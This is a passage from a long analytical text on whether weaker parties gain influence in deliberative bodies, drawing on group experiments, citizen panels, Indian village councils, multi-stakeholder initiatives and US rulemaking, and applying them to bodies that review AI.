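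People can be seen as influential without changing the result. Karpowitz and colleagues deliberately studied authority in the discussion rather than whose preferences won, so their experiment is strong evidence about voice and weaker evidence about influence on the result.

The experiment's unanimity rule, which required five votes in favour, cast in secret, also differs from the consensus rule of most multi-stakeholder bodies. Where silence counts as consent, the other members don't need a quiet member's vote, so they have less reason to ask for her view. A chair could restore some of the protection by asking each member in turn, or by secret ballot, whether they accept the draft.

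Research on mock juries suggests that occupation also affects how much people speak. For *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957), Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins had people from real jury pools listen to a recorded trial and deliberate. Jurors with higher-status occupations spoke more and were more likely to become foreman, and men spoke more than women. The role of juror gives business owners and labourers the same authority, so the jurors must have brought these differences with them.

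Karpowitz and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington in which mock jurors changed their minds more during discussion under unanimity than under majority rule. This could mean that jurors listened to one another more carefully, or that holdouts gave in. Reviewing earlier work, Karpowitz and colleagues also note that minorities rarely persuade majorities in small groups, and that unanimity may eventually pressure them to go along. A rule can therefore give a dissenting juror more time to speak without making her more likely to change the verdict.

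### Facts that only one member knows

A weaker party may have information that nobody else has, like the patients' association with its story about the chatbot. Whether that information reaches the discussion depends partly on how many members have it. In the simplest model, each member who knows a fact has the same chance p of mentioning it, whatever the others do. The fact stays hidden only if all n people who know it fail to mention it, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. It therefore surfaces with probability

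1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each member of a five-person group independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know (p = 0.3), a fact that all five know comes up 83% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. This gap can arise even when nobody hides information or ignores anyone.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed this kind of sampling and a second bias, that members tend to mention facts that favour the option they already prefer. They tested this by asking groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest of each profile was neutral. In some groups, every student read the full profiles. In others, the researchers divided the facts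 so that each student saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. Some of these students also saw all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones.

By this formula, a discussion among these students could mislead them. With p = 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time. On average, the discussion would bring out 2.4 of A's eight good points and 3.0 of his four bad ones, compared with 3.0 good points and 1.2 bad ones for B. The students together know enough to choose A, but the points they mention would favour B.

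In the experiment, 83% of the groups whose members had read everything chose A. Only 18% of the other groups did, although the researchers had told all the students that other members might have different information. Discussion strengthened the initial error in the groups that the researchers had steered towards B, where 61% of students preferred him beforehand and 75% afterwards. These students also remembered more of the winner's good points after talking than before.

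Stasser and Titus split some groups' initial support between B and C, expecting the disagreement to make members share more information, but these groups chose A no more often. The seven groups that chose A without full information all included at least two members who favoured him from the start. Across the experiment, 52 of 56 groups chose a candidate who began with the most supporters, alone or tied. This is discouraging for a single representative who hopes to win over everyone else with strong evidence.

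Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile, and the result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all of them. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend a larger share of the discussion on what everyone already knew. Adding members to widen a body's knowledge may therefore bring less of that knowledge into the discussion than intended.

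Discussing shared facts for longer doesn't seem to improve a group's decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone had than about facts that only some members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

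*Beyond group level* reports two experiments on how people judge new information once they have a preference. It concludes that even if members exchanged every relevant fact, almost half of all groups would still miss the best option, because individuals hold on to the view they formed first. The patients' association may present all its evidence and find that the others have already made up their minds. A chair could try to prevent this by circulating everyone's evidence before members take positions.

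### When the reserved seat is the leader's

Unlike these experiments, India gave people lasting power over a budget, on a large scale and partly by lottery. A constitutional amendment required states to give village councils more control over spending and to reserve a third of council seats and a third of council head positions for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people and decides by majority vote on things like wells and roads. Its head has no veto but is the only member with a full-time appointment.

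West Bengal first reserved ordinary council seats for women. After the 1993 election women held 36% of these seats but headed only 196 of the state's 3,324 councils. The state then reserved headships as well. Officials listed councils by an old administrative number and reserved the headship of every third one, so the choice did not depend on how a village felt about women in politics.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, compared reserved and unreserved councils in two districts: 161 councils in Birbhum, West Bengal, and 100 in Udaipur, Rajasthan. A woman headed every reserved council, compared with 6.5% of the unreserved ones in Birbhum and 1.7% in Udaipur. The researchers examined the formal requests and complaints that men and women brought to the council to find out what each group wanted, and surveyed the villages to see what the councils had built or repaired.

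In both Birbhum and Udaipur, women complained more than men about drinking water, and the reserved councils invested more in it. Women complained more than men about roads in Birbhum but less in Udaipur, and the reserved councils invested more in roads in Birbhum and less in Udaipur. Spending moved towards what local women were asking for. If women had governed differently for some general reason, such as being new to office, road spending would be expected to change in the same direction in both districts. The researchers also found no sign that inexperience, poorer backgrounds or lower hopes of re-election explained the results.

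J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of social policy, explains that these leaders served women better because their own preferences were closer to those of other women. They were no more responsive to women's requests than to men's. For bodies that rely on proxies, this suggests that it matters whether a proxy shares the preferences of the people she represents, and that a duty to consult them may be a poor substitute. Having a woman in charge may also have made it easier for other women to take part. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 165 councils, women were more likely to participate in policy-making if the head was a woman.

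Chattopadhyay and Duflo use a simple model to show why one person's identity can matter even under heavy lobbying. Suppose that the leader's ideal policy is ω, the local elite's is μ, and the leader's own wishes have weight α, a number between 0 and 1. The resulting policy is

x = αω + (1 − α)μ.

Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, the elite wants 0.8, the typical voter wants 0.5, and α is one half. A male leader whose ideal is 0.7 ends up at 0.75. A female leader whose ideal is 0.2 ends up at 0.5, which is what the typical voter wants. Her ideal is further from the typical voter's than his is, but lobbying moves her policy towards what the voter wants and his away from it. If α is close to zero, it hardly matters who leads.

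The Indian evidence is the strongest here that including a group can change real decisions, because a lottery chose the councils and the researchers examined actual public works. But the lottery assigned the headship, the most powerful position, so it doesn't show what one more ordinary seat would have achieved. In West Bengal after 1993, ordinary seats seem to have done little to bring women into the headship. The closest equivalent on a body that reviews AI would be reserving the role of chair for a group, or giving it control of the secretariat that drafts the body's texts.

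### An AI system as mediator

One response to unequal talk is to have members write instead. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. Members ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised versions.

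The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, they trained one member as the mediator and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. In other groups, between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft. Groups also preferred revisions that took account of their criticisms to ones the machine wrote without seeing them, so the revised statements weren't preferred just because they came later.

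The results for minority views are more mixed. Tessler and colleagues' analysis of the texts found that the revised statements took up dissenters' criticisms. But when 155 outside readers compared the machine's statements with the human mediators', they judged the machine better at capturing the majority's view, and their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the minority's view was included. Members' views also moved closer together after they used the machine, which didn't happen when they only read one another's opinions, and support for the majority position grew. A dissenter could therefore find her point in the final text while the group moved further from her conclusion. That may be reasonable persuasion or pressure to conform, and we can't tell which from a measure of agreement.

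The 56% in this comparison is a poor guide to what an AI mediator could achieve today, because the machine used versions of Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and much stronger models now exist. The questions about fairness are still relevant. In Tessler, Evans and colleagues' *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2025), several of the same researchers discuss a tension between broad participation, serious discussion and political equality, each of which tends to come at the expense of the others. They think language models could ease this tension by handling many participants, mediating fairly and supplying trustworthy information, but that this still needs empirical, technical and theoretical work.

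Private writing would prevent interruptions on an AI review board and stop a confident member from using up the time. It would also give considerable power to whoever supplies the mediator, because the system writes the text that everyone else reacts to. If the supplier were a developer whose model was under review, the other members would have good reason to object. Tessler and colleagues also say that fair results depend on users being representative and taking part in good faith, but a company's delegates may exaggerate their objections to pull the draft their way.

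### Volunteers and organised interests

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers who met once, spoke only for themselves and had little to lose. Such groups are good for isolating causes, because when they are randomly assigned a rule, a difference in who speaks is probably due to the rule. The volunteers had neither lawyers nor budgets, so people can stay silent or be ignored even without such resources. The chair of a multi-stakeholder body can't rule out either problem just because everyone behaves well.

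The experiments can't show how large these effects would be among professionals. A paid advocate comes with a prepared list, so her chance of mentioning her most important fact is closer to 100% than to 30%. But Stasser and Titus's students had no reason to conceal anything, while a developer may have good commercial reasons to withhold a test result. A company's delegate may also be unable to change her position without asking her employer, however persuasive she finds the union. A developer can also threaten to leave the talks and release its product anyway, which no volunteer in the experiments could do.

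Under the sampling formula, money could also affect which facts come up. The board of ten from the first section includes five developers. If their trade association pays for a joint briefing before each meeting, all five learn a fact that only one knew, and with p = 0.3 its chance of coming up rises from 30% to 83%. If the union, the patients and the consumers can't afford to meet, a fact that only one of them knows still has a 30% chance. A briefing for the three of them would raise that to 66%. An experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues provides some indirect support for separate meetings, since women talked for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority.

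An outnumbered party may resemble the lone man in the experiment rather than the lone woman. On a panel of four campaigners and one developer, requiring unanimity might make an already confident developer more prominent, as it did the lone man. Unanimity may therefore favour whichever party is outnumbered, whether or not that party is weak. This is only an analogy, because none of these experiments varied the number of companies at the table.

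The Indian lottery was an experiment with elected politicians, but experiments with organised interests are possible too. A body with more qualified applicants than places could draw lots to fill its working groups and then compare the groups' drafts. This would give direct evidence of whether adding a union or a patients' association changes the text.

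## Observation of citizen panels and public assemblies

Citizen panels choose their members by lot, and researchers have surveyed these members and recorded what they say. Other researchers have transcribed village meetings in India that anyone can attend. Participants in both discussed real public policy, so the records can show whether inequalities seen in the laboratory, such as women speaking less than men, persist outside it.

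### How organisers fill a panel

Organisers usually begin by inviting a random sample of the population. Random selection is meant to prevent the exclusion that occurs when a meeting is open to everyone but only organised, confident or angry people come. It also avoids Olson's problem, because it includes people who would never have paid for a delegate, and organisers often pay participants and cover their travel.

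Random selection can leave out small groups. If 10% of the population belongs to a minority, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of including nobody from it. To prevent this, organisers use stratification, dividing people by characteristics such as age, sex and education and filling a set number of places from each group.

Two other features are meant to give every member a say. Briefing materials provide the main facts and the arguments on each side before the discussion, so that people who know little about the subject can take part. Trained moderators keep confident speakers from using up the time and invite quiet members to speak.

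Most people invited to join a citizen panel decline, and often only a few per cent accept. Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people to a panel on AI, and half of them follow the subject. If 6% of the followers and 2% of the others accept, 300 of the 400 volunteers will follow AI. A panel drawn at random from these volunteers would be 75% followers, compared with 50% of the population. Matching the panel to the population by age and sex might not help, because people of the same age and sex can differ in how closely they follow AI.

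How much this skews the panel's opinions depends on how far the two halves disagree. If 60% of followers and 40% of the others want faster releases, the public is evenly split and the panel starts with 55% in favour. At 90% and 10%, the public is still evenly split but the panel starts with 70% in favour. Organisers could ask volunteers how closely they follow AI and give each half an equal number of places. They would still rely on the 2% of non-followers who accepted, and these people may differ from the other 98% in ways that no questionnaire covers.

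### Deliberative Polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, one of the best-studied kinds of citizen panel. A random sample of people fill in a questionnaire about a policy, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policy in small groups with a moderator, and question a panel of experts. They then fill in the questionnaire again, anonymously. Nobody asks them to agree or reach a joint decision, and moderators discourage shows of hands.

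Researchers who run these polls pooled the results of 21 of them, 11 in the United States, five in Britain and the rest in the EU, Bulgaria, China and Australia. The data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. The researchers wanted to know whether groups move towards the opinions of their socially advantaged members, which they call domination. They treated men as advantaged, and also people above the median in education or income. Opinions ran from 0 to 1, and the measure of domination was

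D = R(Ā₂ − Ā₁),

where Ā₁ and Ā₂ are the group's average opinion before and after the discussion. R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. For example, if a group starts at 0.60, its men start at 0.70 and the group ends at 0.65, D is 0.05. A negative D means that the group moved away from the advantaged members' initial opinion.

D was positive in between 44.7% and 48.5% of the 2,601 combinations of group and issue, depending on the kind of advantage. If advantaged members regularly got their way, it would be positive much more than half the time. The average was 0.008 for gender, −0.013 for education and almost exactly zero for income. These shifts are tiny. In a group of 20, three people each moving 0.1 away from the advantaged members' opinion would produce an average of −0.015 if nobody else moved.

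Participants did change their minds, moving by an average of 0.20 on the scale. Groups became more moderate slightly more often than more extreme. Their members' opinions moved closer together in about 60% of cases, though usually not by much.

This is good evidence that discussion among unequal people doesn't have to end in the views of the better-off, but it doesn't rule out some kinds of exclusion. The researchers split education and income at the median, so a skilled worker just below it counts as disadvantaged along with someone who has almost nothing, and the measure could miss harm to the poorest. An average can also hide a lot of movement in opinion within a group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments, and that this rearranges opinions in ways that standard measures of polarisation may not detect. D measures only opinions, so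 it can't show whether anyone felt able to speak.

### Who argues well in a Deliberative Poll

*Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)* (Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2016) studies the discussions at a poll held in Brussels in May 2009. Over three days, 348 people from across the EU discussed migration and climate change with simultaneous interpretation. The researchers coded all 944 speeches on migration in 13 of the 25 small groups.

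The researchers used six standards: giving a sophisticated justification, referring to the common good, showing respect for others' arguments, showing respect for migrants, asking questions, and telling personal stories. Participants met a standard if they did what it described at least once. Only about 10% met all six, but 28% both gave a sophisticated justification and showed respect for others' arguments. The researchers then combined the six standards into a single scale of deliberative ability.

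Gender made no reliable difference to a participant's score, but class did. Working-class participants scored 0.39 points lower than others, on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation. Working-class Western Europeans scored about the same as other Western Europeans, but the gap was about 0.7 points among Southern Europeans and 1.0 among Central and Eastern Europeans. Working-class participants from Central and Eastern Europe offered no sophisticated justifications during the discussion.

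Gerber and colleagues suspect that inexperience with European affairs explains more of this gap than regional ways of speaking do, because the gap was larger in countries that had joined the EU more recently. Translation could also have made some speakers sound less sophisticated, but controlling for it did not change the main results. The scoring may exaggerate the gap, though, because people who spoke more often had more chances to meet each standard. People with lower scores were also somewhat more likely to report keeping thoughts to themselves because they feared others' reactions (a correlation of −0.28), so at least some of the inequality probably reflected reluctance to speak as well as differences in skill.

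In Brussels, the participants who gave the most sophisticated justifications were also more likely to tell stories, which complicates Sanders's case for testimony. A chair who makes room for stories may give good speakers another way to persuade, although inexperienced speakers may still find it easier to tell a story than to make a general argument.

The researchers also tested whether arguments changed minds. Groups that heard better-justified arguments changed their opinions on immigration more, but not consistently in one direction. This roughly fits Cohen's ideal, but it is less reassuring if some participants can't make such arguments, because the group then responds to other people's reasons and not to theirs.

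### Village assemblies in South India

Indian law requires villages to hold a public assembly, the gram sabha, at least twice a year. Any citizen can attend, question officials and ask for public works, but the assembly only advises the elected council. Participants are not chosen by lottery, and the assemblies lack the other protections of a Deliberative Poll. People speak in front of neighbours they will see the next day, and officials can choose whether to answer them.

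In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) used software to analyse transcripts of public assemblies in rural Tamil Nadu. They measured whether people spoke and whether others heard them, judging the second by who set the agenda and who received a relevant answer from officials. The assemblies gave citizens real opportunities to challenge officials and demand information, but women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant answer.

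Women were more likely to be heard in villages where the council presidency was reserved for a woman, although having a woman as president had no detectable effect on how many women came, how often they spoke or for how long. This shows that influence can rise without a detectable increase in speaking time. The result fits the evidence from reserved headships in West Bengal and Rajasthan, where it also mattered who held the most powerful position.

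A programme for poor women had almost the opposite effect. The state government organised women into self-help groups that gave them credit and job training and linked them to local government. In *Unheard Voices* (2017), the same three researchers compared assemblies in villages with the programme and in similar villages without it. The programme nearly doubled the number of women who attended, and women spoke about 45% more often. But they were no more likely to set the wider agenda or to get a relevant answer from officials.

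Because the government did not assign the programme at random, the two sets of villages may have differed in ways the matching missed. The discussion also shifted towards the programme's own activities and away from topics that citizens had raised themselves. A sponsor can therefore increase participation and unintentionally change what people talk about. For a body reviewing AI, paying for training and travel might bring in more speakers from unions and patients' groups while leaving developers free to ignore their questions.

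### Why the results differ

The findings from the Deliberative Polls and the village assemblies seem to conflict partly because researchers measured different things. The pooled polls show where opinions ended up, while Gerber and colleagues recorded how people argued and Parthasarathy and colleagues recorded who got an answer. A working-class participant in Brussels could therefore score badly on justification even as her group moved towards her opinion, and a woman in Tamil Nadu could speak at length without getting a reply about the water supply.

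Participants in a Deliberative Poll have little reason to defer to anyone. They are mostly strangers who give their final opinions in private and then go home, and nobody in the room controls something the others need. By contrast, village officials have that kind of control over other members of an assembly. Developers on an AI review board have it too, since they hold the test results and can usually release the model whatever the board thinks. The village assembly is therefore the closer comparison on this point, even though its members are ordinary citizens and not organised groups.

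The lack of pressure to agree probably matters too. Members of a group asked for consensus tend to converge whether or not the arguments justify it, and a public show of hands lets hesitant members see which side is winning. The pooled results come from a format that avoids both, so they can't show that a consensus body with good moderators would be free of domination. They also can't show which feature of the format was responsible for the results, because all 21 polls shared most of the same features.

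### Citizen panels on AI

AI companies began sponsoring public panels and similar exercises in 2023. Meta's were the closest to a Deliberative Poll. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran a community forum on generative AI for Meta with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the subject, which was how chatbots should advise people and how far they should behave like humans. Most participants accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Meta did not commit to following the results, and even if a later product matched them, that wouldn't prove the forum had changed it.

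That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted online on one another's statements and could add their own, but did not meet to discuss them. The organisers turned widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The experimental model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

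Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, and credited the public exercise for it. The participants did influence the product, but one principle is a small change, and Anthropic decided which of their ideas to adopt.

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to people outside the company to design and run experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". It suggested questions such as how an assistant should present disputed views and how far users should be able to personalise it, and said the results would not be binding for the time being. In early 2024 the company announced a team to work on building public input into its models' behaviour. The grants produced methods and a new team, but neither gave the public a say in a particular decision.

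In August 2025 OpenAI published a larger exercise of its own, in which more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to the same prompts. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly matched. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. The participants did not deliberate together, so this was a survey rather than a panel, but its effects were more visible than those of many panels because people could compare the old text with the new one.

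In 2025, Stanford's lab also announced a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. Its sponsors include Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Shared sponsorship makes it harder for any one company to steer the discussion, but all the sponsors still have an interest in people using AI agents.

Each of these exercises was about how a product should behave. Participants could influence that behavior but not the decision to launch the product. They were not asked whether a company should release a particular model, how long outside testers should have with it, or what a safety framework should require.

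### Can better design repair exclusion?

Critics such as Sanders and Young predict that deliberation will favour the privileged. Defenders of citizen panels reply that unequal discussions are badly designed ones. The pooled polls support the defenders to a fair extent, since randomly selected groups with balanced information and good moderation did not regularly adopt the views of men, graduates or the better-off. The critics' prediction is too strong if they mean it to cover every kind of deliberation.

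EuroPolis is harder for the defenders to explain, because some of its poorest participants still spoke less despite all of these protections. Organizers could do more within the format, such as holding practice sessions for newcomers. But evidence from Tamil Nadu suggests that help with speaking may not be enough when someone else controls the reply. Women there got more answers when a woman held the presidency than when more women attended and spoke.

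Selection by lot is also hard to apply to a multi-stakeholder body. A union sends a delegate because she can speak for its members and commit it to a deal, and a randomly chosen worker can do neither. A body could include a citizen panel alongside the organised groups, but the panel would need some power of its own, because if it could only advise, the company could go ahead with what it had already planned.

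Moderators also can't fix a poorly chosen question, because the sponsor chooses it before they start work. A panel on chatbot personalities could be run fairly and still have no bearing on safety. The companies could ask the same participants harder questions, such as how many days of outside testing a model should have before release. Participants would need some technical explanation, but they wouldn't need to be engineers to judge how much delay is worth accepting to reduce a risk.

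## Surveys of many institutions at once

Recordings of panels and village assemblies show what happens inside a meeting. To find out whether weaker parties do badly across many permanent institutions, researchers have to use less detailed evidence, such as membership lists, rule books and the comments that groups send to officials. But a pattern found across forty institutions can't be due to one bad chair.

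### Forty standard-setting initiatives

The broadest survey of multi-stakeholder bodies is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the human rights nonprofit MSI Integrity (MSI stands for "multi-stakeholder initiative"). It covers 40 initiatives, including Fairtrade International, the Fair Labor Association and the Global Network Initiative. In the Global Network Initiative, internet companies, campaigners, investors and academics agree how companies should respond to government censorship and surveillance. To qualify for the survey, an initiative needed more than one kind of stakeholder on its main governing body. It also had to set standards for its members, operate in more than one country and affect human rights, so the survey leaves out forums that only host discussions.

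MSI Integrity says its researchers read more than 1,500 pages of policies and procedures, observed some initiatives' meetings and interviewed hundreds of people, including staff, members and people whose rights were at stake. They judged the initiatives mainly on published information, because they think a body that gives the public assurances should publish enough for outsiders to check those assurances. They also invited all 40 initiatives to review the data. The interviews took place over a decade, for different projects, so they can suggest how exclusion works but can't show how common each problem is.

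Nearly all the governing bodies (98%) include both companies and civil society organisations, and 40% include governments. Only five initiatives (13%) include people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or residents near a mine, and these people don't have a majority on any governing body. Being in the minority matters less under a consensus rule than under voting, because one member can block a proposal. On the other 87% of governing bodies, affected people have no seat, so they can neither block proposals nor vote on them.

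*The New Regulators?* (2017), an earlier survey by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, covers 45 initiatives. Two researchers separately recorded what each initiative published on its website, and a third resolved any differences. Civil society was the largest group on 18 of the 43 governing bodies they could compare, and industry on 16, so civil society doesn't generally lack seats. But on 17 of the 43, the largest group outnumbered every other group by at least two to one. On three, including the palm oil industry's main certification body, companies outnumbered every other group by at least four to one, and no voting rule offset their advantage.

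Some of the 2020 findings concern what the initiatives require, which is closer to evidence of influence. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, more than half encourage or mention a living or fair wage, but only one requires companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Of the 27 initiatives with a complaints procedure, three require input from the people harmed when deciding on a remedy. Workers probably want both requirements, though some may fear that a binding wage rule would drive buyers to other suppliers.

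### Four mechanisms

MSI Integrity concludes that the initiatives entrench corporate power in several ways. The first is that civil society organisations stand in for affected people without being equipped to do so. "Civil society" has no clear boundary, so a seat may go to someone from a charity or university with no connection to the communities concerned. Even organisations with such connections have different aims and must spend time agreeing on a common position before they can negotiate with the companies.

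Governing an initiative is also technical work. Members have to read drafts, follow arguments about auditing methods and attend meetings, often abroad. A large company can assign staff to this, whereas a small organisation may have to take someone off other work. MSI Integrity thinks organisations from poorer countries are at a particular disadvantage, although many of the standards apply mainly to producers in those countries.

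Delay makes this disadvantage worse. Suppose each round of talks costs every member $20,000. A campaign group with $100,000 to spend can afford five rounds. Because the old rule stays in force during the talks, a company that opposes a reform doesn't have to win the argument if it can keep asking for further consultation until the sixth round.

Finally, reformers need the companies' agreement, because major changes generally require a majority or a consensus. Where the existing rule is lax, a company that likes it can refuse to change it, which is the fallback problem from the theory of unanimity. Companies can also leave, and MSI Integrity reports that some members have withdrawn when they did not want to remedy abuses. A board that fears losing members may therefore ask less of them than its voting rules allow.

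Only the last mechanism depends much on the decision rule. Poor proxies, technical work and delay would also hurt weak parties under majority voting. An essay in MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs* series traces the trouble to companies' role in originally designing the bodies meant to oversee them. If that is right, the voting rule may be a product of corporate power. The survey can't separate these explanations because it has no comparison group of institutions that work differently.

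### A founder's reply

Bennett Freeman, who helped found or govern four of the initiatives, replied in *Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast* (2020), on the blog of Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. He argues that the founders wanted a baseline where governments could not or would not act, and never meant the initiatives to replace governments. He also thinks that initiatives with such different purposes are hard to judge together. The four he knows have developed ways to make companies show campaigners and other members what they have done to meet their commitments.

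Freeman defends the model but concedes that organisations from poorer countries took too little part in founding the four initiatives. He also says that the Fair Labor Association, a labour rights body, suffered from having no trade unions on its board. This is a clear case of a weak party lacking a seat. Freeman and MSI Integrity therefore disagree more about whether the initiatives were worth having than about who was missing.

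Both have reasons to favor their own conclusions. Freeman is defending institutions he helped build, while MSI Integrity had decided by 2020 to promote businesses governed and owned by workers and communities. Freeman is right that it is difficult to prove an initiative prevented an abuse, but this also makes it impossible for him to show that the initiatives succeeded. MSI Integrity found that only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years.

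Outside research gives a more mixed picture than the title *Not Fit-for-Purpose* suggests. MSI Integrity itself acknowledges that systematic reviews have found some benefits for affected people, though these are sparse and often depend on context. *Effects of Certification Schemes for Agricultural Production*, a 2017 review led by the economist Carlos Oya, pooled studies from low- and middle-income countries and found that certified farmers received higher prices and earned more from the certified crop, but hired workers' wages did not benefit. The review covered incomes rather than governance, so it can't show who influenced the standards. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people benefit less the further they are from the negotiations, since farmers sell to the companies that use the labels and hired workers are a step further away.

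### Who gets a government rule changed

US federal agencies provide a useful comparison for judging whether consensus is to blame, because they show how weak parties fare without it. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and then decides on the final text alone. Commenters don't need a seat and have no veto.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether this process favours business. They analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters asked for with how the final rule differed from the proposal. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. An open invitation was therefore not enough to give other groups influence, even though submitting a comment takes far less effort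 than attending years of board meetings.

Business also has an advantage at a less visible stage, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules before agencies publish them. Interest groups can lobby during this review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules. Rules were more likely to change if only business groups had lobbied, but not if only public interest groups had. Groups choose when to lobby, so some of this pattern could arise because businesses are better at spotting rules that are about to change anyway. Still, the difference is hard to explain if public interest lobbying works just as well.

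Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the president did not. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A patients' association might therefore gain more from recruiting a company that shares some of its interests, if there is one, than from writing a better comment.

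Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis is a harder test, since the public was angry with the banks and paying attention. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) examines the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. Regulators received about 8,000 letters before they drafted the rule. Most came from the public, and the great majority of those were near-identical form letters. Financial firms wrote long, technical letters and met regulators much more often, so counting letters alone would overstate the public's role.

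*Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, a working paper from the early 2020s by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, extends this to many financial rules by linking comments on them to data on the organisations that sent the comments. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, and rules were more likely to change in the ways they asked. Olson's theory of who organises predicts the difference in who comments. The difference in influence suggests that including more groups won't give them equal influence, perhaps because rich organisations can pay for the legal and technical detail that agencies find useful.

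Business therefore does better than other groups even where one official body decides alone and nobody can block the result. This weakens the claim that consensus causes the exclusion MSI Integrity found. Consensus may still make the exclusion worse, but this comparison can't show whether it does, because a comment process and a standards board differ in many other ways, including who created them and whether companies must follow the rules.

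### Negotiating a rule instead of commenting on it

Cases where the same agency used both procedures allow a closer comparison. Under a 1990 law, a US agency can use negotiated rulemaking, in which a committee representing the interests that a rule would affect tries to agree on a draft by consensus. This normally means that every interest on the committee must concur. If the committee fails, the agency writes the rule itself. The committee is a multi-stakeholder body with a regulator as its fallback, much like the second version of the hypothetical board of ten.

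In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese checked whether negotiating rules saved time and prevented lawsuits, as advocates had promised. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), negotiated rules took just under three years on average, hardly less than other rules. Six of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules ended up in court, a higher share than for its other significant rules. Coglianese argued that negotiation creates new disputes, such as who belongs on the committee and whether the final rule matches the agreement. Philip Harter, an early advocate of the procedure, disputed how Coglianese had measured the time and counted the lawsuits.

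Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) reached a more favourable view in *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making*. They interviewed participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and six comparable ordinary ones. The negotiators were more satisfied with the process and the resulting rule, and reported learning more.

These results are compatible, because committee members may be glad they served even when an outsider, or a member who thinks the agency broke the agreement, sues. Interviews with participants also leave out the views of parties who weren't on the committee. The EPA chose which rules to negotiate, and it had good reason to pick those where agreement looked likely. That should have made the negotiated rules less prone to lawsuits, so their high rate of lawsuits is more striking, although twelve rules are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

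Neither comparison shows whether environmental groups influenced the negotiated rules more than they could have by sending comments. Satisfaction is poor evidence of influence, because people can enjoy being consulted by an agency that then does what it had planned. In theory, negotiated rulemaking should treat weak parties better than a voluntary initiative does, because if negotiations fail, a public agency writes the rule, whereas a failed voluntary initiative leaves no rule at all.

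### Eighty AI projects

*To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives in which most consulted people on narrow details and few gave them real power over decisions. The description matches *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), in which Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed research papers. They searched computing and AI conference proceedings for terms like "participatory" and "co-design", then kept papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods and left out those that only called for participation or criticised it.

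Two of the researchers coded each paper by asking why the project involved people, what those people could affect, who they were, and what form their involvement took. For each question, they placed the project on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a team consults people about their preferences. At the second, it includes them in discussing options, and at the third, it collaborates with them to create the options. At the highest, participants own the process and help decide both the design and how the work is done.

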